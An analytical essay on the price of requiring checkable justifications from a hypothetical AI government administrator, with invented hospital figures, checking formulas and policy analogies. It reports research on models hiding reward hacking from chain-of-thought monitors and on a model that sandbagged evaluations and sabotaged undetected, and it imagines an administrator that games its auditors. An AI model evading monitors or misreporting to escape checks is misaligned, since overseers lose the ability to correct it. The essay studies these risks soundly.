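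The same caution applies to replacing the auditors with a panel of AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but produced no comparable gain for most of the other models. In panels of three copies of one model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up after discussion 26% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, lone judges gave up the right answer 11% of the time and corrected a wrong one 28% of the time.

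Auditors with an independent critic are most likely to catch a false claim if the critic can point to something they can check. If the critic says only that the forecast is probably wrong somewhere, the auditors face the obfuscated arguments problem again. They could then treat the forecast as unproven and refuse the plan, which would protect the region from a persuasive administrator but would sometimes mean rejecting a plan that was right.

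## How much policy quality legibility costs

When auditors refuse a sound plan because nobody can settle a dispute about its forecast, the people it would have saved die. The price of legibility counts losses like this, and its size depends on who checks the plan and how long they have:

price(*c*, *t*) = V(best plan) − V(best plan that checker *c* accepts within time *t*)

V is whatever the government wants from the plan, such as deaths averted. The loss from legibility is the difference in V between the best plan the administrator can find without restrictions and the best one that passes the check. It can't be negative, because the plans that pass are a subset of all the plans. It shrinks if a more competent checker, or one with more time, can accept more of the good plans. But it is also zero for a checker who approves everything, so a small loss is desirable only if the checker also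 rejects bad plans.

A government can lose value in four ways:

1. It may make the administrator think only in steps that people can follow, so the administrator never finds some of its best plans.
2. Some good plans have no justification short enough for the checker to verify.
3. The checker wrongly rejects some good justifications.
4. Checking takes time, and nobody benefits from a plan while the checker is reading it.

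The first loss comes from restricting how the administrator thinks, and the second from restricting what it may submit. A government could impose either restriction without the other.

### The hospital example with invented figures

Suppose the administrator reorganises hospitals for a whole country instead of one region, and its best plan would avert 400 deaths a year. The figures in this example are invented.

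| Arrangement | Deaths averted a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, no justification needed | 400 | 0 |
| Administrator reasons only in legible steps | 310 | 90 |
| Administrator thinks freely but submits only justifiable plans | 340 | 60 |
| The same, with 5% of good plans wrongly rejected | 323 | 77 |

The loss of 90 comes from controlling how the administrator thinks. The administrator can't use any calculation that people are unable to read, even to search for a plan that would be easy to explain afterwards.

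An administrator that thinks freely loses only 60 lives a year. It gives up the plans that have no short justification, but it keeps the plans that are hard to find and easy to defend. Without those plans, the stricter arrangement leads to 30 more deaths a year, but it lets the government read why the administrator chose its plan, which helps it look for hidden motives.

The figure of 323 is 95% of 340 and assumes that a region keeps its present hospitals if the audit office wrongly rejects its plan, which would happen to about three regions out of 67. The loss shrinks if the administrator can submit a second plan for a rejected region. If its second-best plans would avert 320 deaths a year across the country and the office judged them independently of the first, the expected total would be 0.95 × 340 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 320, or about 338. In practice, an office that rejected one plan because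 it distrusted the forecast would probably reject the next for the same reason. Second attempts also give bad plans another chance to pass.

Auditors would probably wrongly reject more than 5% of good plans. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected a third of the correct answers to science questions. If auditors rejected good hospital plans at that rate, the country would avert about 227 deaths a year instead of 323. The administrator that reasons legibly would avert 310, assuming reviewers could follow its reasoning without making such mistakes. On these figures, letting the administrator think freely is worthwhile only if auditors wrongly reject less than about 9% of its good plans.

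The table doesn't account for delay. Suppose a plan is useful for ten years, until medicine has changed enough to need a new one. With a six-month review, the plan would avert 323 deaths a year for nine and a half years, or about 3,070 in all. Suppose a full year of review would let the auditors verify a plan that averts 355 deaths a year instead of 340. With the same 5% of wrong rejections, the country would avert about 337 a year for nine years, or 3,035, so the longer review would save fewer people despite producing a better plan. If the plan were useful for 20 years, the longer review would save more, about 6,410 people compared with 6,300.

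### What it costs to keep a model's thinking readable

Researchers have measured the first kind of loss in language models. These models solve hard problems by writing out their working in a *chain of thought*. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can compute only so much in one step, so it writes down a partial result and reads it back before going on. People or other models can search these notes for signs of bad intentions. *Monitorability* is how well such methods let overseers work out what a model is doing, for example whether it will cause harm.

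Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training these notes to look good is risky. Their model sometimes cheated on programming tasks and wrote that it was going to cheat. When they penalised it for such thoughts, it learned to go on cheating without mentioning it. They suggested that developers may have to accept a *monitorability tax*, forgoing whatever they could gain by training the chain of thought directly. Later that year Melody Guan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, described another form of this tax, in which a developer runs a smaller model that writes many notes instead of a large one that writes few. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power.

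The measured losses vary a lot with the task. Models that know both Chinese and English tend to mix the two in their working, which makes it harder to read. When Yihao Li and colleagues (2025) forced one such model to use a single language, its accuracy on maths problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. Shibo Hao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-2, a small, old model, do part of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. It got 97% right on logic puzzles that required planning, compared with 77.5% when it wrote its working out, but 34% on school maths, compared with 43%. A hospital plan seems more like the planning puzzles, but results from a model that gets most school maths problems wrong are weak evidence about an AI administrator.

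In the prover-verifier games, the loss seems to depend on which restriction researchers impose. OpenAI's prover scored 60% instead of 80%, but Kim and Lee's system, which used a separate solver and translator, lost almost nothing. The 310 and the 340 in the hospital example differ in the same way.

Newer designs make it possible to estimate how much extra computing power readable reasoning takes. A *looped Transformer* passes its work through the same group of layers several times before it writes anything down. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, reports studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, so the more readable design needs two to ten times as much for the same performance. OpenAI used the method for part of GPT-6 Astra, but its researchers said they had limited it to keep the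 model's reasoning legible. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes dividing a model into specialised modules, which would make it easier to see which abilities the model is using. Its estimate is more hopeful, with similar designs losing the equivalent of only a few percentage points in cost.

A government could easily afford to make up this kind of loss with more computing when decisions are rare and important. If planning a country's hospitals took $1 million of computing, using ten times as much would add $9 million, or about $3,000 per death averted for a plan that averts 310 deaths a year over ten years. This is harder for an ambulance dispatcher that must answer within seconds, because longer reasoning takes more time. More computing also helps only if written reasoning can eventually reach the same plans, and it might never do so if an administrator's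 best ideas depend on concepts it can't put into words.

Readability is also getting harder to keep. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card calls the fall "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. However, OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and saw no evidence that it hides reasoning inside ordinary text.

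A later version seems to continue the trend. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He adds that monitors who see both the model's notes and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. The researchers measured what a model can solve without writing anything down, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that had learned to predict text better could solve more without writing, and some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers call both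 measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

These findings about Astra and its successor suggest that the monitorability tax will rise, so a developer may have to give up more to make the next model as readable as the last. They don't measure the accuracy lost, let alone any resulting deaths. According to Kahn, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics that he expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the new architecture, though he thought there were ways to strengthen it.

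### Simple rules that lose almost nothing

Some public decisions lose almost no quality when they are made legible. COMPAS, the secret tool that Wisconsin judges consult in sentencing, can use up to 137 facts about a defendant. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested it on records from Broward County, Florida, where its predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend were right about 65% of the time. A formula using only two facts, age and number of previous convictions, was right about 67% of the time.

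In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin denies that accuracy and simplicity generally conflict in high-stakes decisions. One of her examples is a rule that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rule was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data.

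Her explanation is that many models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is most plausible where outcomes depend heavily on chance. Whether somebody reoffends may depend on a job offer or a phone call from an old friend. No model has that information, so making a model more complicated improves its predictions very little.

*Simple Rules to Guide Expert Classifications* (Jung et al., 2020) gives a method for writing such rules. It chooses the few facts that best predict the outcome, fits a standard statistical model to them, and rounds the weights to small whole numbers that a person can add up without a computer. In tests across 22 areas, the simple rules rivalled complex models that used far more information. The paper looks most closely at judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial, where a rule that used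 only a defendant's age and number of missed court dates did better than the judges. This comparison relies partly on estimates, because nobody can observe whether jailed defendants would have come to court if released.

The loss in quality can also shrink as people get better at building readable models. In the 1990s, the neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk scored 0.86. The score is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Doctors thought the network too dangerous to use because nobody could inspect it, so they used a simple formula that scored 0.77. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues built a pneumonia model whose every component a doctor can read as a graph. It also scored 0.86, slightly better than the complex models they compared it with. A simple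 formula scored 0.84 in their study, so some of the original gap may have come from how the earlier researchers prepared the data.

Chess is different. Until 2020 the program Stockfish judged positions by rules programmers had written and tuned for more than a decade, such as penalties for an exposed king. That August its developers began using a small neural network instead. In 60,000 test games the new version was about 90 rating points stronger, enough to take roughly 63% of the points against the old one. Chess involves no luck, and a position's value can depend on how a dozen pieces interact, so there is much more for a complicated model to learn.

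Ambulance dispatch and bail probably resemble the Florida data more than they resemble chess, and a government could reasonably insist on simple rules there. The hospital plan is harder to classify because deaths after surgery depend a lot on chance, but the administrator also has to combine hundreds of wards, staff rotas and roads, whose interactions may matter as much as those of chess pieces. The rules of Rudin and Jung also only predicted what would happen to a person. An AI administrator would design arrangements that nobody has tried, which might be most of its advantage. Even a simple model that accurately predicts the outcomes of existing options can't match an option that its designers never thought of.

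### When the Federal Reserve published its arguments

A duty to be open can also change how people think. For years the US Federal Reserve taped the meetings of its interest rate committee to help staff write the minutes, and members believed the staff then recorded over the tapes. In October 1993 they learned that transcripts had survived, and the Fed agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Economists can therefore compare discussions that members thought were private with later ones that they knew the public would eventually read.

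Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the two periods in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), using software that sorts words into topics. They expected that members might prepare better because outsiders would judge them, but might also avoid saying anything unusual. Both effects should be stronger for new members, who have less of a reputation to rely on, so the economists compared new members with experienced ones.

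The economists found both better preparation and more conformity. When the committee discussed the state of the economy, new members covered more topics and cited more numbers after 1993. When it discussed what to do about interest rates, they joined in less, kept to fewer topics and talked more like the chairman, Alan Greenspan. New members' words also had more influence on what others talked about later, which suggests that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

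The study measured what committee members said, not whether they set better interest rates. The Fed also began announcing its rate decisions immediately in February 1994, which could have affected the discussions. Still, the study shows why losses in human institutions may be smaller than the formula implies. The formula assumes that the administrator's ability stays the same when some of its plans are ruled out. But people who know they will have to defend a decision may work harder on it, and the best plan that passes could then be better than anything they would have produced in private.

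This benefit probably doesn't carry over to an AI administrator, which has no career to protect and doesn't prepare less carefully when nobody is watching, unless its training has taught it to. The conformity seems more likely to carry over, because a system that learns from officials' approval may propose whatever they already favour. The main reason to have an AI administrator is its unusual plans, so even a little conformity could make it much less useful.

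### Whether giving reasons slows regulators down

Caputo describes a "scrutability tax" on American agencies in the form of delay, cost and defensive paperwork. His example is the national limit on fine particles in the air, a single number that the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it published a 200-page explanation where the law requires a "concise" statement. It estimated that the stricter limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032, so delaying a rule like this by even a year could lead to thousands of deaths. Nobody knows how much of the three years the agency spent giving reasons, since it also had to review the science.

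Federal rules often take years to issue. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 rules in 2009 and found that they took about four years on average, and one took nearly 14. In 2012 it reported that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took more than seven years on average to issue a standard.

Rules can be slow to complete without the duty to give reasons being the cause. In 2010 Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied federal rules issued over more than two decades, comparing those subject to more procedures with those subject to fewer. They found little sign that procedures seriously hold agencies back. Some procedures were associated with faster completion, perhaps because agencies organise their work earlier when they face a deadline or a hearing.

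Their data cover only rules that agencies tried to write, but an agency that expects to lose in court may not try. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in 1990 that this happened to the road safety agency that later lost the *State Farm* case. After courts demanded better evidence for its standards in the 1970s, it turned increasingly to recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend but did less for safety. Similarly, the administrator in the hospital example might never submit a plan because it has learned that the auditors reject plans of that type, and records of delays would not show that loss.

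An AI administrator could write 200 pages in minutes and answer 700,000 comments in an afternoon, so nearly all of the delay would come from the people who check its work. An official who spent one minute on each answer would need nearly six working years. More officials could share the reading, but somebody would still have to combine their findings and decide. The administrator could help by stating early which few facts the decision depends on, so that the officials could check those first. But it would then be directing their attention as they reviewed its own plan.

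### Why the price may grow

If the administrator improves and its checkers don't, the first term in the formula rises, while the second rises only as far as the checkers can follow. Suppose a new version finds a plan that averts 600 deaths a year, and the best plan the auditors can verify improves from 340 to 370. The loss from requiring a verifiable plan then grows from 60 deaths a year to 230. The country still averts 30 more deaths a year than before, so a larger loss doesn't mean that policy is getting worse, but it does give ministers more reason to stop asking for justifications.

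Mathematicians have worked out exactly how a similar price grows in one narrow problem. Suppose that a planner sorts people into groups so that the members of each group are as similar as possible. A computer can often do this better if nobody has to be able to state the groups simply. Anupam Gupta and colleagues proved in 2023 how much worse the result can get if people must be able to work out their group from a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are you over 60?". With *k* groups, the total difference between people and the centres of their groups can increase by a factor of up to

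1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1))

The factor is 2 for two groups, about 3.7 for nine, and about 6.2 for 100, so it rises more and more slowly as the problem gets more complicated. These figures come from worst cases that mathematicians built on purpose, and the factor is usually much smaller for ordinary data. The formula measures the effect of complexity, not of the gap between a planner and its checkers, so it supports only part of the argument.

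There are also reasons to expect the loss of policy quality to shrink over time. A stronger administrator may explain its plans more clearly, and Roytburg and colleagues found that an accurate model needn't be hard to follow. People can also learn from a stronger system. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a chess program much stronger than any human, and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then found more of AlphaZero's moves in new positions that relied on the same ideas. If health economists could learn similarly from the administrator, some of its plans would become justifiable a few years after it proposed them. However, these grandmasters were already among the best players in the world, and a new idea in chess takes much less time to test than a new idea about hospitals.

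Whether requiring legibility reduces policy quality more as the gap in ability between the AI and its checkers widens probably depends on the kind of decision. Interactive proofs let a weak checker verify exact claims, such as whether 19 ambulances could cover every address, however strong the prover is, so a wider gap needn't increase the loss in policy quality. For forecasts, the checker has to judge assumptions, and the loss seems likely to grow.

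Governments would also have trouble measuring how much policy quality they lose by requiring checkable justifications. They can observe how the approved plan performs but not how the rejected plans would have performed, so they have to rely on the administrator's own estimate of the best plan's value. An administrator that wanted fewer checks could claim that audits led to 500 extra deaths a year, and the auditors couldn't easily disprove it.

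Where results come quickly, a government can measure how much policy quality it loses by requiring legibility. It could let the administrator dispatch ambulances however it liked in a third of the districts, restrict it to rules that auditors had approved in another third, and leave the rest to human dispatchers. After a few months, the difference in response times between the first two groups would show how much the restriction slowed ambulances, and comparing the second group with the third would show how much better or worse the restricted administrator did than people. Ambulance dispatch probably loses less quality from being made legible than most decisions do, so the loss for hospital closures could be much larger.

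## When the cost is worth paying

In the national example, a government that accepts only checkable plans averts 323 deaths a year instead of 400. It gives up those 77 lives, but its auditors stop some plans that would have killed people. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how often the administrator's plans are faulty and how many of the faulty ones the auditors catch.

Let *q* be the chance that a proposed plan is faulty and *L* the harm that a faulty plan does. The checker wrongly accepts a share *f* of the faulty plans. *V* is the value of the best plan, and *C* is the value left under checking, after the government has lost the plans nobody can justify and the sound ones that the checker rejects by mistake. If a region whose plan fails the check keeps its present hospitals, the average results are:

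- (1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* for a government that accepts everything
- (1 − *q*)*C* − *qfL* for a government that checks

Checking is therefore better when

*qL*(1 − *f*) > (1 − *q*)(*V* − *C*)

The left side is the harm the checker prevents, and the right side is the value lost by checking sound plans. Suppose that faulty plans across the country would cause 1,000 additional deaths a year and that the checker accepts one faulty plan in five. The two sides are equal when *q* is 77 / (77 + 800), or about 8.8%, so the government should check if more than about one plan in 11 is faulty.

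| Value kept under checking (*C*) | Faulty plans accepted (*f*) | Checking pays if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 323 | 20% | 8.8% |
| 323 | 60% | 16% |
| 380 | 20% | 2.4% |

In the middle row, the checker misses three faulty plans in five, so it is worth using only on a less reliable administrator. In the last row, the administrator can justify every plan without loss, and the only remaining loss comes from wrong rejections, at 5%. Checking is then worthwhile even if only one plan in 40 is faulty.

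The same reasoning can show how thorough a check should be. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), which analyses chains of AI agents that pass work to one another, compares the added cost of a stricter check with the harm it would prevent. If 10% of hospital plans were faulty, reducing *f* from 20% to 10% would save ten lives a year and would be worthwhile as long as it reduced *C* by less than 11.

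The formula leaves out the auditors' pay, which hardly matters for a national hospital plan but could matter a lot for thousands of small welfare decisions. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated companies, argues that full review is worthwhile when checking costs much less than doing the work, as when software copies figures from a form, but not when it costs nearly as much as deciding.

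### When refusing every plan is better

A government can also refuse every plan the administrator proposes, which averts no deaths and causes none. Checking is better than refusing everything only when (1 − *q*)*C* is greater than *qfL*. If 5% of plans are faulty and the checker misses a fifth of them, checking is the best of the three policies when *L* is between about 1,800 and 30,700 deaths a year. Below that range, the government should accept everything. Above it, the government should refuse everything, because the few faulty plans the checker misses do too much damage.

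*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) reaches a similar result for AI agents deciding whether to trust stored information. As the stakes rise, an imperfect check can become worthwhile and then stop being worthwhile, so the agent needs to be able to refuse without checking first.

Some checkers aren't worth using at any level of risk. Checking can be the best policy at some value of *q* only if *f* is smaller than *C*/*V*, meaning the checker lets through a smaller share of the faulty plans than the share of value it preserves from the sound ones. In the hospital example, *f* must be below about 81%. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed this test on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

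### Measuring the checker with planted files

A red team can estimate *f* by planting files and measuring the share that the auditors approve. It doesn't need to plant many. If the auditors approve ten out of 50, *f* is probably between 11% and 33%, and the break-even value of *q* varies only between about 8% and 10% over that range.

A larger problem is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that turns questions into database queries and withholds low-confidence answers. Checks by an AI judge withheld 70% to 90% of planted errors, but the system withheld only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. If *f* were 56% instead of 20%, the hospital threshold would rise from 8.8% to 15%.

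The share of planted errors that AI reviewers catch depends on who plants them and how well they hide them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) put errors of varying severity into papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The best AI reviewers caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle ones, and nearly every system did better as the errors became more blatant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An audit office should therefore plant files that leave something out, such as a better plan or a group of patients.

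People do no better by this measure. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found on average about three of the nine major errors that researchers had put into papers. But reviewers who miss two errors in three may still reject most faulty plans, because one serious error is enough reason to reject a plan. The test therefore has to count approvals of whole files.

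Auditors also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. So *f* may rise as the administrator improves, and auditors who see many planted files during a test may be more alert than in an ordinary year.

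Planting false files all the time, the obvious remedy, could improve detection but also cause more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms. For hospitals, more false alarms would mean more sound plans rejected and a lower *C*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve detection over having two people read each scan, so a second independent audit team might work as well as planted files.

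### How often the administrator is wrong

*q* is harder to estimate, because nobody knows which of the administrator's own plans are faulty. If the administrator had reorganised 33 regions without a failure, people could be 95% confident that *q* was below 8.8%. To be equally confident that it was below 2.4%, they would need 122 regions without a failure.

Asking the administrator how sure it is doesn't avoid this. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that an auditor without known correct answers can't establish in general whether an AI system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, even by asking a second AI model. It also proves that the rarer the system's errors are, the more known answers the auditor needs. With an error rate of 2%, the minimum is roughly 50, which for hospitals means 50 reorganisations whose results people already know.

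The government can partly get round this problem by estimating *q*(1 − *f*) directly, since it is the share of all plans that are faulty and that the checker rejects. Suppose the audit office rejects 14 plans out of 100, and a separate team that investigates those 14 for a year finds that nine were faulty. Checking then prevents 90 deaths a year and leads to at most 77, so it saves lives overall, however many faulty plans got through unnoticed. The government still has to trust an estimate of *V* − *C*, and the second team may share the audit office's blind spots. A low count of confirmed faults wouldn't prove that checking was useless, since an administrator that learns from rejections might submit fewer faulty plans.

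### How the four views treat the rule

People who think governments owe citizens reasons believe this holds even when *q* is low. If 1% of plans are faulty, checking prevents eight deaths a year but leads to 76 others, so the rule implies dropping it. Vredenburgh could reply that Josef K. would have had the same complaint if his court had convicted the wrong person only once in 100 trials, because he still couldn't have answered the charge. Danaher, who accepts trade-offs, could add the value of giving reasons to the left side of the formula. To justify checking at a *q* of 1%, he would have to value giving reasons at more than 68 lives a year.

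The justification owed to residents is also different from a check by auditors, whose approval doesn't give residents reasons they can follow. But much of what Lazar demands, such as disclosing which rules and data the system used and who authorised it, doesn't rule out any plan. A government could publish that information with almost no loss of life, whatever *q* is.

People who rely on results can accept the formula as it stands. They would stop checking once the record showed that *q* was low enough, though for hospitals the record may never be long enough to show this.

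The rule is most useful in practice to supporters of expert auditors. Each possible checker has its own *C* and *f*, so a government can compare a panel of professors with a panel that has an AI critic and choose the one that saves more lives. The critic is worth adding if it exposes more faulty plans without leading the panel to reject too many sound ones.

Yudkowsky would probably dispute the figures. He expects a system that wants to deceive people to hide its faults where they can't look, which would put *f* close to 100%. He also thinks the harm could be everyone's death. On those assumptions, checking is useless and the only sensible policy is to refuse. Christiano expects checkers with AI help to keep *f* much lower. Planted files can test part of this disagreement, but they can't show whether the administrator is saving its best deceptions.

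### Four ways to handle a plan that nobody can check

Suppose the administrator's best plan has no checkable justification. The government could keep the present hospitals, adopt the best plan that does pass the check, try the unexplained plan for a limited time, or ask parliament to openly accept it without reasons. The table uses the same invented figures as before and assumes that a plan lasts ten years, that a trial exposes a faulty plan after one year, and that the government can then undo it completely.

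| Arrangement | Deaths averted in ten years if *q* is 10% | If *q* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Best justifiable plan | 2,707 | 1,661 |
| Reversible trial | 3,500 | 2,500 |
| Accept without reasons | 2,600 | −200 |

If the plan was sound, refusing it means 4,000 people die who would have lived, so refusing is less safe than it looks. Refusing is still the right choice where the possible harm is enormous and there is no acceptable alternative.

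The best justifiable plan should usually be the default for decisions that people can't reverse. But an administrator with a hidden motive could exploit this default by writing a strong case only for the plan it prefers and claiming that it can't justify the others, so a rival system from another developer should have the chance to write the case for those.

A reversible trial does best in both columns, but only because of the assumption that the government can undo it. That assumption is realistic for ambulance dispatch but not for hospital closures. If nobody can reverse the closures, a trial is the same as accepting the plan without reasons. A clause that ends the administrator's authority after a year doesn't change this, because it won't reopen the hospitals.

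### End dates that don't end things

Governments already grant unusual powers for limited periods. Rost's example is the Roman dictator, who could serve for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and resigned. Rost attributes such restraint to the community's ability to punish a dictator who stayed on. Citizens might not be able to punish an AI administrator that did the same.

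El Salvador shows how a time limit can fail. In March 2022, after gangs killed dozens of people, its legislature suspended several constitutional rights for 30 days, including the right to a defence and the 72-hour limit on detention without seeing a judge. On 24 November 2026 it approved the 57th extension by 57 votes to one, according to Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026). Diario Co Latino's *Nuevas Ideas prórroga régimen de excepción un mes más* (2026) reports that the previous extension passed without discussion in committee, and that the aid group Socorro Jurídico Humanitario counts at least 580 deaths in state custody.

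The government credits the measure with a large fall in murders, and official figures show more than 1,260 days without a murder since it began. But ministers now justify renewing it by citing encrypted messaging, extortion and attempts to recruit minors, according to Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026). If the government can use both a rise and a fall in murders to justify the power, no change in the murder rate will end it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed in 2004 that each renewal of emergency powers should need a larger majority than the last, but that rule wouldn't have stopped a vote of 57 to one.

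A government testing an AI administrator should decide beforehand which result would end the trial. For ambulances, the trial could end if the median response time is more than 30 seconds longer than in districts with human dispatchers. An independent registrar should measure the results.

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire unless legislators renew it. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without an individual court order for each target. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Congress extended it in April 2026 by ten days and then by 45. It expired on 12 June.

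Collection continued, because the law keeps existing court authorisations in force until they run out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The surveillance court had approved another year in March. In November the director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had caused no substantial fall in the number of messages collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*

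The clause has still had some effect. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reports that officials want a renewal before the new Congress meets in January, because that Congress would probably add stronger warrant requirements. But legislators find it hard to give up a power they have come to depend on. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the US government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. A health service would have even less choice when the trial ended if it had sent its human dispatchers home, so it should keep enough of them in practice to take over.

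### Accepting a plan without reasons

Parliament could instead vote for the 400-life plan while admitting that nobody can check it. The nearest existing practice is classified decisions, which governments ask the public to accept without seeing the reasons. But a judge or a committee can read a classified file, while nobody could assess the administrator's reasons.

Secrecy has failed under Section 702 even with a judge overseeing the surveillance. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to search filters that let analysts retrieve Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications or records that the law requires, but it still approved another year of surveillance. The government missed its own 13 September deadline for releasing the ruling, which was still secret in October, according to WIRED's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*.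 Meanwhile, the FBI's director claimed that over 99% of the bureau's searches followed the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, points out that agencies could hide searches made through the filters from any audit by not logging them.

Written records matter even when the public can't see them at the time. The FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, contained 17 significant errors and omissions. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an essay by the pseudonymous commentator Locke Step, argues that an inspector general could count the mistakes only because there were applications to read.

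An open vote on the hospital plan would need a similar record. Parliament should publish the administrator's estimate of the benefit, the justifiable plan it turned down, and the names of the members who voted for the unexplained one. It should also keep the administrator's complete working, even if nobody can follow it yet, because later researchers with better tools may find out whether there was a fault and whether the administrator knew.
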